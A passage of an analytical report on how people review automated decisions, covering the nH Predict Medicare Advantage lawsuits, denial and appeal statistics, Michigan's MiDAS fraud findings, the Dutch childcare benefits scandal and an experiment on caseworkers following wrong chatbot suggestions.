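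In *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff called the order an important indicator that lawsuits of this kind are gaining traction. But the order is a ruling about which evidence is relevant, and Elkins expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

### *Barrows v. Humana*

The estate of JoAnne Barrows and four other plaintiffs make much the same allegations against Humana. They say that its employees were not allowed to depart from nH Predict's output, that those who did faced discipline or dismissal, and that Humana refused to give patients their nH Predict reports.

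They also allege a pattern in how Humana handles appeals. According to their complaint, a patient who wins before a Quality Improvement Organization may soon be denied again, after Humana and naviHealth request updated records, and has to file another appeal. If the patient reaches an administrative law judge, Humana agrees to pay. The case then never reaches the Medicare Appeals Council, the last stage of review within the government, so the Council does not examine the use of nH Predict.

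This resembles what Australia's royal commission established about Robodebt, where the department accepted losses in individual cases and kept its method from public view. That Humana did the same is still an allegation. A new denial might also be legitimate, because a patient who needed daily therapy one week may not need it the next. Determining which explanation is right would require comparing the patient's condition at each decision and finding out why Humana settled.

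Medicare normally requires people to complete its five-stage appeal process before they go to court, and Humana argued in its defence that the plaintiffs had not done so. The plaintiffs admitted this, but said that Humana had prevented anyone from finishing the process by paying at a late stage.

On 15 August 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky dismissed part of the case against Humana and allowed the rest to continue. The plaintiffs had already conceded that federal law overrode three of their eight claims. On the appeal requirement, the court held that the contract and good-faith claims concerned a process that members had allegedly paid for and not received, and did not depend on whether Humana should have paid for anyone's care. The plaintiffs brought these two claims for everyone who bought a Humana Medicare Advantage plan, including people who never asked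 for care. The proposed group in the UnitedHealth case includes only members who lost benefits through the alleged use of the tool.

As in the Cigna ruling, the court assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. The statement in the ruling's background that Humana uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions is therefore a summary of the complaint, not a finding. Humana answered the complaint in September 2025, according to Georgetown Law, which tracks the litigation.

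### The latest steps in both cases

Like the Cigna plaintiffs, both groups want permission to represent many other members. In the Humana case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to request it and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond. The court has not yet set a trial date.

In the UnitedHealth case, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to make the same request. Both sides can gather factual evidence until 11 March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

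In August 2026 UnitedHealth also asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars court challenges to a price that a company has filed with a regulator. This could be a serious obstacle to the claim that members overpaid. The plaintiffs replied that UnitedHealth had known about their theory since 2023, had missed the deadline for new defences by more than a year, and had waited almost three months to file its request after first telling them of its plan.

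### What the filings cannot yet show

A complaint's description of a pattern and a sworn declaration's description of the intended procedure are not enough to show what usually happened. That would take records from many stays, including the forecast, the planned and actual review dates, the coordinator's reasons for a referral, what the medical director opened, and the decision.

Those records could help show which account is right. If referrals clustered around the predicted discharge date even among patients whose therapists reported slow progress, the forecast was probably influencing coordinators. If medical directors extended coverage in a substantial share of referred cases, they were clearly doing more than confirming the forecast. A low share would be as ambiguous as a low override rate, because coordinators might be referring only patients who no longer qualified.

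Agreement between forecasts and actual stays would also be ambiguous. It could mean that the model predicts well, or that staff end coverage on the predicted date regardless of what the patient needs. Coordinators' messages and performance reviews could help distinguish these explanations, as could cases in which the treating doctor wanted a longer stay.

Such a sample may be feasible. UnitedHealth has offered records for a statistically valid random sample of the people the plaintiffs hope to represent, and says the plaintiffs never responded. The plaintiffs had suggested a sample of notices and nH Predict reports in October 2025. If the two sides agree on a sample that includes both notices and reports, it would be much better evidence of the forecast's influence than the eight stories in the complaint.

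## What denial and appeal figures show

The lawsuits have not yet produced a public sample of naviHealth's cases, but Congress and federal auditors have obtained figures on millions of requests for post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay. Most of these figures show how often insurers refused care and how often they reversed the refusal on appeal, but one study examined a random sample of denials from 2019 to find out how many were wrong.

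### Admission denials from 2019 to 2022

In the UnitedHealth case, Judge Elkins cited the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The subcommittee sought records from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS, which covered almost 60% of Medicare Advantage members. Its staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages, including minutes, emails and training slides. The report's interpretations are those of the Democratic majority staff who wrote it, but the denial rates come from the insurers' own data.

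The rates cover requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer more intensive therapy than skilled nursing facilities, and long-term acute care hospitals treat critically ill patients who need a long stay.

| Facility | Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
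| Skilled nursing | UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| | Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| | CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | UnitedHealthcare | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| | Humana | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| | CVS | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| Long-term acute care | UnitedHealthcare | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| | Humana | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
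| | CVS | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for the three types of care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its overall denial rate hardly changed, rising from 7.3% to 7.6%. Regulators collected only the overall rate, so they could not have seen the increase for the three types.

### Why the timing does not identify a cause

UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation in these years, and the subcommittee identified 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed the insurer's post-acute requests. naviHealth's forecast could plausibly have contributed to the denials, but the denial rate for nursing facilities had already risen fivefold between 2019 and 2021, and naviHealth brought staff and procedures as well as a forecast. During the pandemic, the government also relaxed some admission rules, and some insurers suspended prior authorization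 in certain areas.

The figures for the other two insurers complicate the explanation further. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, yet it denied a smaller share of nursing facility requests in 2022 than in 2019. CVS denied a larger share than UnitedHealthcare in every year, so UnitedHealthcare may partly have been catching up with a stricter insurer. Neither comparison rules out that nH Predict increased denials, because Humana's rate might have jumped when it first hired naviHealth, before these figures begin, and the insurers may have used naviHealth differently.

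The figures measure decisions about admission, whereas the lawsuits mostly concern coverage that ended during a stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions. A company presentation from January 2022 described a care coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay, but UnitedHealthcare said the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the tool decided admissions.

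A denial rate can rise without new software. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, and the subcommittee found no documents tying the increase to predictive technology. It pointed instead to two training sessions in late 2021, each with more than 120 reviewers, which stressed the high cost of these hospitals. The timing is weak evidence here too, because the rate had already risen to 49.5% in 2021 and had been 57.3% before the pandemic.

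A better test would compare reviews of similar requests with and without the software. UnitedHealthcare seems to have done something like this in early 2021 with another model. That model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. According to committee minutes, initial testing produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", and the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. This result links software to denials more directly than the yearly rates do, but it doesn't show whether those denials were correct. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

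### What internal documents reveal about reviewers

The insurers said that their software could only approve requests and that a person had to issue any denial. But such software still determines which requests people must review. In 2019 CVS tested a model that predicted whether a request would succeed, with one setting to maximise savings and another to maximise automatic approvals. With the second setting, CVS would have paid over $8 million more for care that its staff thought it should refuse. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2% of Medicare Advantage requests for inpatient care but only 2.0% of those for post-acute care. CVS first used the model for admissions in 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

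Other CVS documents describe the staff who handled requests the software did not approve. For 2019, the company expected Medicare Advantage requests for surgery and other procedures to rise 16%, while the team reviewing them would shrink from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each person would have had about 28% more requests. Reviewers could see the software's recommendations, though CVS said it did not direct reviewers to read them. In a January 2022 email about reducing "unnecessary" referrals to doctors, a manager implied that the doctors' denial rate would be a measure of success. By that measure, the process would look worse if a doctor approved many of the referred cases.

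In October 2022, CVS estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 admission reviews would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It compared this with the value of its 225,000 denials, which it put at $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each.

Humana used a script to tell newly hired doctors that the "vast majority" of requests for long-term acute care hospitals would not meet the criteria. This may accurately describe past cases, but new reviewers also learn which answer to expect before they read their first file. UnitedHealthcare's committee heard that a separate tool, which pointed reviewers to relevant evidence, cut six to ten minutes from each review. Reviewers were still responsible for checking that evidence.

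One document directly relevant to the lawsuits appears to record an nH Predict forecast of 16.6 days for a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. A single case cannot establish a pattern, and the forecast may have been accurate. The subcommittee concluded only that insurers "may be pressuring" reviewers to follow predictive technology in some cases, relying partly on press reports.

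### The newest yearly figures

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the broadest count, using data that insurers must report to the government. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

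Denial rates are hard to compare because each insurer chooses which services need approval. An insurer that demands approval for routine care will receive many requests it readily grants, which lowers its denial rate. Multiplying the denial rate by the number of requests per member gives a different picture:

| Insurer | Requests per member | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
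| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

UnitedHealth's denial rate was more than twice Humana's, but the two companies issued about the same number of denials for their size.

Traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, denied 22.9% of prior authorization requests in fiscal year 2024. It requires them for only a few services, some of which it chose because of past overuse, so the rate does not mean it is stricter overall.

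In a 2023 American Medical Association (AMA) survey that the subcommittee cites, 73% of physicians said that prior authorizations had increased over the previous five years. KFF's count per Medicare Advantage member barely changed, from 1.7 in 2019 to 1.8 in 2023. Both can be right, because membership grew rapidly and the physicians also treat patients with other insurance. In the AMA survey, 24% of physicians also reported that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. The survey records what physicians believe happened, so this figure does not measure the rate of harm.

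Less is known about how widely insurers use AI in these decisions. CVS's internal figures from 2022 show that it automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for procedures and 11% of those about facility admissions and length of stay. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, considered calls to make insurers report the software behind each decision. In 2024 it concluded that the benefit did not justify the extra work.

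### Appeals over nursing facility admissions

KFF's totals combine every kind of care. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) obtained more specific figures for June 2024 from 19 large Medicare Advantage insurers. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) says that the insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, with rates at individual insurers ranging from 0.4% to 23%. People appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

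naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials when patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* blames naviHealth's algorithm for these reversals. LeadingAge represents care providers, who lose income when insurers refuse admission. The inspector general's figures do not separate the effect of software from that of staff, instructions or the mix of patients. LeadingAge also points out that the figures exclude requests to continue a stay, which facilities submit two to four times per patient on average. Most of the nH Predict claims concern decisions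 on these later requests.

Appeals were much less successful for the more expensive facilities. In a companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, the inspector general found that insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The reversal rate for rehabilitation ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The three largest insurers again had higher denial rates than most. MedCity News (2026) reports that CVS denied 80% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals, Humana 72% and UnitedHealth 71%, compared with 42% for the other insurers.

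### Why a "90% error rate" is not an error rate

The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that patients appeal about 0.2% of denials and win about 90% of those appeals. The plaintiffs treat the second figure as nH Predict's error rate. Applied to 100,000 denials, their figures give:

- Appealed: 0.2% × 100,000 = 200
- Reversed: 90% × 200 = 180
- Upheld: 20
- Never appealed: 99,800

If every appeal was decided correctly, the alleged figures are compatible with anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of the 100,000 denials being wrong. The lower figure includes only the 180 denials reversed on appeal, and the higher one adds all 99,800 that were not appealed.

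If people appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of wrong denials lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The table gives these bounds for several sets of figures. One set comes from a 2018 inspector general's report, summarised by the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which covered refused payments as well as prior authorization. The appeal rates for post-acute care come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

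| Denials | Appealed | Reversed | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth complaint (alleged) | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Inspector general's 2018 report | 1% | 75% | 0.75% | 99.75% |
| All prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13.3% | 82.3% |
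| Long-term acute care, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13.0% | 77.0% |

Even when more than a third of patients appeal, the range of possible error rates is too wide to be very useful. Narrowing it requires an assumption about the patients who did not appeal. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the unappealed denials would be wrong less often than the appealed ones. But appealing takes energy, time and help, and a very ill patient with a strong case may lack all three.

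Even if every patient appealed, the 90% would not be nH Predict's error rate, because the tool forecasts length of stay, among other things, while an appeal determines whether Medicare's rules entitle the patient to coverage. A denial could be wrong even if the forecast was accurate, for instance because a doctor misread the patient's notes. Measuring the tool's errors would require comparing its forecasts with the care patients turned out to need, including patients who never received a denial.

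### Why insurers reverse denials

A reversal may mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, but KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents needed to justify the service. The insurer could then have been right to refuse the incomplete request and to approve it once the doctor sent the missing documents. If this explained every reversal, the lowest possible share of wrong denials in the table would fall to zero.

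UnitedHealthcare's emails partly support this explanation. In January 2023 a working group discussed the high rate of successful appeals over post-acute care. About 15% of naviHealth's requests were arriving through an older website that lacked the checklist naviHealth used to collect information. The group wanted better records at the start, which would help patients. It also discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal, which would do less for patients who received equally poor decisions but were unlikely to appeal.

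A review may be inadequate even when documents are missing, because a reviewer with time and authority could ask for the missing page before refusing, as Australian officers contacted employers before Robodebt. LeadingAge reports that appeals over nursing facility admissions took six days on average, and patients usually waited in hospital during that time.

Insurers may also reverse a denial they still consider correct. If an insurer upholds its own decision, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there can lower the plan's public star rating, a connection that a Humana training presentation made explicit. KFF suggests that some insurers would rather concede, since few patients appeal. This could help explain why insurers so often reversed denials for nursing facilities, where a stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000, and did so less often for long-term acute care hospitals,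 where one costs $43,000. The rules for the two kinds of facility also differ, so cost may not be the reason.

Some insurers told the inspector general why they had a 40% denial rate for people who already lived in a nursing home. They said these patients could get therapy at the home without a separately funded stay, or were too impaired to benefit from daily sessions. That may be true of many patients, but an appeal rate cannot show how many. The Better Medicare Alliance, which advocates for Medicare Advantage, told Fierce Healthcare that the 2024 data predate insurers' commitments to require fewer approvals and decide faster.

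### What a random sample adds

Avoiding the selection problem requires examining denials whether or not the patient appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this. According to RISE Health's *OIG report on prior authorizations raises concerns about MA beneficiary access*, it used a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials, with cases drawn separately from different groups.

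The reviewers found that 13% of the prior authorization denials met Medicare's coverage rules. The inspector general estimated that, at that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused 84,812 requests in 2019. With a simple random sample of 250 denials, the true rate would be roughly 9% to 17%, though the exact margin depends on how the sample was stratified. Refused transfers to post-acute care were among the most common errors, often because the insurer claimed that a cheaper setting would be enough.

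Comparing this with appeals from the same year shows how misleading an overturn rate can be. In 2019 people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those. Treating the overturn rate as the error rate would put wrong denials above 80%, about six times the reviewers' figure. Counting only the reversals as errors would give about 6% of all denials, less than half the reviewers' figure. If the two sets of figures are comparable, about 8% of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong.

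The 13% figure covers many kinds of care and predates most of UnitedHealthcare's increase, so it cannot be applied to nH Predict. A similar sample of naviHealth's denials would be more informative, particularly if it included decisions to end a stay. Independent doctors could judge each case twice, first on the file the medical director had and then on the complete medical record, to show how much missing documents mattered.

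More than one doctor would have to read each file, because some cases have no obvious answer. When Humana gave seven of its reviewers the same sample case in June 2020, four voted to deny admission to a long-term acute care hospital and three to approve it.

According to LeadingAge, the inspector general now plans an in-depth review of a sample of post-acute case files. CMS is separately testing the collection of denial figures by type of service and expects to require them from all plans in 2027. Those figures would reveal increases like UnitedHealthcare's sooner, but would not show which denials were wrong. UnitedHealth's own latest audit does not show this either. It found minor problems in how the company develops its medical policies but did not evaluate how reviewers apply them, according to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

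## Michigan's fraud findings and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Federal auditors had to estimate wrong Medicare Advantage denials from a sample, but Michigan re-examined more than 60,000 fraud findings from its unemployment system, MiDAS, that nobody had appealed. It reported separately on findings made by a computer alone and those that had also involved an investigator. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials examined the files that software had flagged, but families still ended up with ruinous debts.

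### How MiDAS issued fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs and recovers overpayments. An overpayment is fraud only if the claimant intentionally misled the agency. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes the financial pressure on the agency before it introduced MiDAS, its automated system. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. The software company FAST Enterprises configured MiDAS to follow the agency's rules, and the system began issuing findings in October 2013.

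The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit by five claimants. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the judge was ruling before any trial, but he drew on documents and sworn testimony. The automated process worked as follows:

1. The software flagged a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
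2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper.
3. It applied the agency's "logic trees", which are chains of fixed rules. A late or missing reply produced a finding of intentional fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, even from someone who also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.
4. It issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
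5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then had the tax authorities intercept the person's refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took money from their wages.

The program could not establish what a claimant had intended. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May. She did not answer it, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo was partly responsible for missing the questionnaire, because she had agreed to check the account and admitted deleting the agency's email alerts, but her failure to answer was not evidence that she had lied.

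MiDAS also averaged income, much as Robodebt did. A consultancy, CSG, had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied better information. One notice listed another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, as having earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency's director turned off automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. When the US Department of Labor warned in September that an automated system could not make these decisions, she replied that the agency had found no such limit in the regulations.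 The Labor Department formally found a violation that November.

### What staff involvement could mean

Employees could issue fraud findings too, but they used the same logic trees. The computer file recorded who took each step and marked automatic steps with the word "batch". In Kristen Mendyk's file, automatic steps moved cases from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still said an examiner had made the findings.

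Michelle Davison's file had employees' names beside every step but one in the relevant period. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived. She gave the agency her new address in December 2014, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and in January 2015 the agency issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017. Her case suggests that an employee's participation may add little if nobody asks the claimant what happened. The judge similarly concluded that, for all five plaintiffs, the logic trees determined the result whether an employee or the software applied them.

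CSG had recommended partial automation, in which the software would suggest a decision and an examiner would review it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject the software's suggestion but not to accept it, which would have made agreeing the easier choice. The ruling does not establish that the agency adopted this rule. CSG also urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered it too punitive.

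### What the re-review found

In late 2016 the agency reported that it had re-examined 22,427 fraud findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) described these as cases handled solely by computer and compared the 93% with an interim reversal rate of 44% for cases with some staff involvement.

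The final figures are different. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

| Original finding | Cases re-reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flag, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

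The 93% therefore describes an early batch. If that whole batch belonged to the computer-only group, the agency reversed about 74% of the group's other 17,768 cases. Across both groups, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% to more than 60,000 findings, which would mean about 56,000 errors, far more than the state found.

A reversed fraud finding did not necessarily mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in most of these cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not to pay a penalty several times as large. In other cases, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, but the claimant had not earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits for.

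A state audit found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Unappealed findings were wrong nearly as often, at least among those the computer made alone. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the overturn rate far exceeded the estimated share of wrong denials. A likely reason for the difference is that MiDAS applied the same faulty test of intent to everyone, so claimants who appealed did not have unusually strong cases.

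### Why 85% and 44% are not an experiment

The lower figure is what one would expect if investigators prevented some false accusations, since they could contact claimants and might learn that a discrepancy was an honest mistake. But 44% is still close to 10,000 wrong findings, so involving an investigator did not reliably prevent them.

The difference between the two groups' error rates does not measure the investigators' effect, because cases were not randomly assigned to the groups. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), cases in the second group involved contact with the claimant as well as staff involvement. The first group probably had a larger share of people who never received a questionnaire, since failing to respond could by itself lead to a fraud finding. The cases sent to investigators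 may also have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. Either difference would have given the second group a lower error rate even if the investigators had no effect.

The re-review also left out every case in which an investigator had cleared the claimant, since it covered only people who had received a fraud penalty. The published error rate therefore doesn't show what share of the false flags investigators caught. Suppose the computer sends them 100 flagged cases, of which 20 are fraud and 80 are not. If they correctly clear 64 of the 80 innocent people, 36 findings of fraud remain and 16 of them are wrong, which is 44%. The error rate would also be 44% if the computer sent only 36 cases, 16 of them involving innocent people, and the investigators cleared nobody.

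A proper test would have randomly assigned similar flagged cases to the software or to an investigator, then had independent reviewers check all the outcomes, including the cleared cases. It would also have recorded what the investigators did, since "staff involvement" might mean a long conversation with an employer or a few clicks.

After August 2015, the agency said that trained staff investigated every potential fraud case. But a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, which represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2016) that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically. Another critic told Metro Times that people were now applying many of the same abusive standards. Both claims are allegations, but the second is consistent with the court's description of employees using the logic trees. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

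### How the Michigan lawsuits ended

The first federal case, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a 2017 settlement. The state agreed to suspend collection of debts from the automated system and review its fraud findings. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Grant Bauserman sought compensation in a second case, in the state courts. He alleged that he had protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but that the agency took his tax refund before ruling on the protest. The agency later declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a majority of the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for such a violation of their constitutional right to a fair process. The court assessed the claim as alleged and did not decide the facts.

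The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that about 3,200 people would share the money. The agency acknowledged that roughly 40,000 people had been falsely accused, but the settlement group included only those who had paid money or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

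In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for two supervisors because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated "clearly established law". Plaintiffs must meet that standard to hold officials personally liable, so the ruling does not mean that MiDAS treated claimants fairly.

### The Dutch risk model and the officials who used it

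The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and childcare costs, and settles the final amount later. Over more than a decade it wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded repayments out of proportion to their mistakes. Some owed tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the administration used a statistical risk classification model to help choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that had turned out to be correct or incorrect, and officials manually reviewed the new applications with the highest risk scores. The model did not calculate debts or decide whether a parent had committed fraud.

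Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could ask a parent for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. But they could not tell whether the score reflected an unusual number of childcare hours or something about the parent, so they could not dismiss a bad reason for suspicion.

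One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the administration had unlawfully used nationality when looking for organised fraud, and had kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. In 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million. An official could have checked every flagged parent's invoices fairly and still had no way to notice this discrimination.

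### All-or-nothing recovery and the group investigations

The debts were large because of the law and how the administration interpreted it. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the administration could reclaim the entire benefit for the year.

Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parent should pay €2,000. The parent can prove paying only €1,800. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit in line with the costs actually paid:

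- Proportional benefit: €10,000 × (€11,800 ÷ €12,000) = €9,833
- Proportional repayment: €167
- All-or-nothing repayment: €10,000

An official could review this file carefully, correctly identify the missing €200 and still demand €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict interpretation for years. It changed course in October 2019 and ruled that the administration could set a proportional amount. The law had arguably allowed this all along, but officials and lower courts had acted as if it did not.

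Staff also caused harm without the model. In 2014 a team investigating suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven had the benefits of about 300 client families stopped before establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised this treatment in 2017. The same year, Sandra Palmen, an internal legal adviser, warned that the administration had acted wrongly and should compensate the families, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The administration also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it labelled as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

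A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament, the administrative courts and the government, which resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024 that all three branches of the state had failed, and warned that a similar scandal could happen again.

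These findings partly separate the causes. The model affected who was checked, and its use of nationality made that selection discriminatory. If the administration had chosen files at random, it would have checked different parents, but those with small gaps in their records could still have lost the whole benefit. Proportional recovery would have kept many debts small, but it would not have made the selection fair. Neither change would have stopped staff from cutting off whole groups of families on suspicion.

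### Which conditions for effective review failed

The two systems failed at different points. No one reviewed Michigan's fully automated findings before they took effect, so the table covers only the findings that involved employees.

| Condition | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Failed where staff had to follow the logic trees | Failed for the size of the debt while the strict interpretation applied |
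| Case information | Failed where nobody had evidence of intent | Failed because officials did not know the reason for the score |
| Enough time | Unknown | Unknown |
| Freedom from penalty for disagreeing | Unclear, though CSG proposed extra approval for overrides | Unclear, though managers disregarded a legal warning |
| Visible effect on outcomes | Unclear without the number of people investigators cleared | Too weak to prevent full recovery over small errors |

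Better information would have helped in both places, though not equally. A Michigan investigator who learned that a claimant had made an honest mistake could have rejected the fraud finding if the agency had let staff depart from the logic trees. A Dutch official who learned why the model had flagged a parent might have recognised discrimination and closed the file. But if the parent could not account for the last €200, the official would also have needed the authority to ask for less than the full €10,000.

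## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

In an experiment, researchers can assign cases at random, which nobody did with Michigan's flagged cases. They give people cases with known answers, show them a machine's recommendation for each, some deliberately wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong ones. For comparison, another group decides the same cases unaided, or each participant answers before seeing the machine's recommendation.

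Researchers call it a commission error when someone follows a machine's wrong recommendation, and an omission error when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A medical director who signs an unjustified denial proposed by software makes a commission error.

### How much damage a wrong recommendation does

For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for food stamps but do not decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw what looked like a chatbot's answers, which the researchers had fixed in advance so that each person's set was between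 53% and 100% correct.

On average the suggestions helped, with caseworkers who saw them answering 70% of questions correctly, compared with 49% in the control group. Even the least accurate chatbots raised scores by 8 percentage points. But on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw the wrong suggestion were right only about 19% of the time, compared with 38% for the control group. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut the share of correct answers by about two-thirds from the control group's 75%. Many caseworkers therefore gave up an answer they would probably have found on their own.

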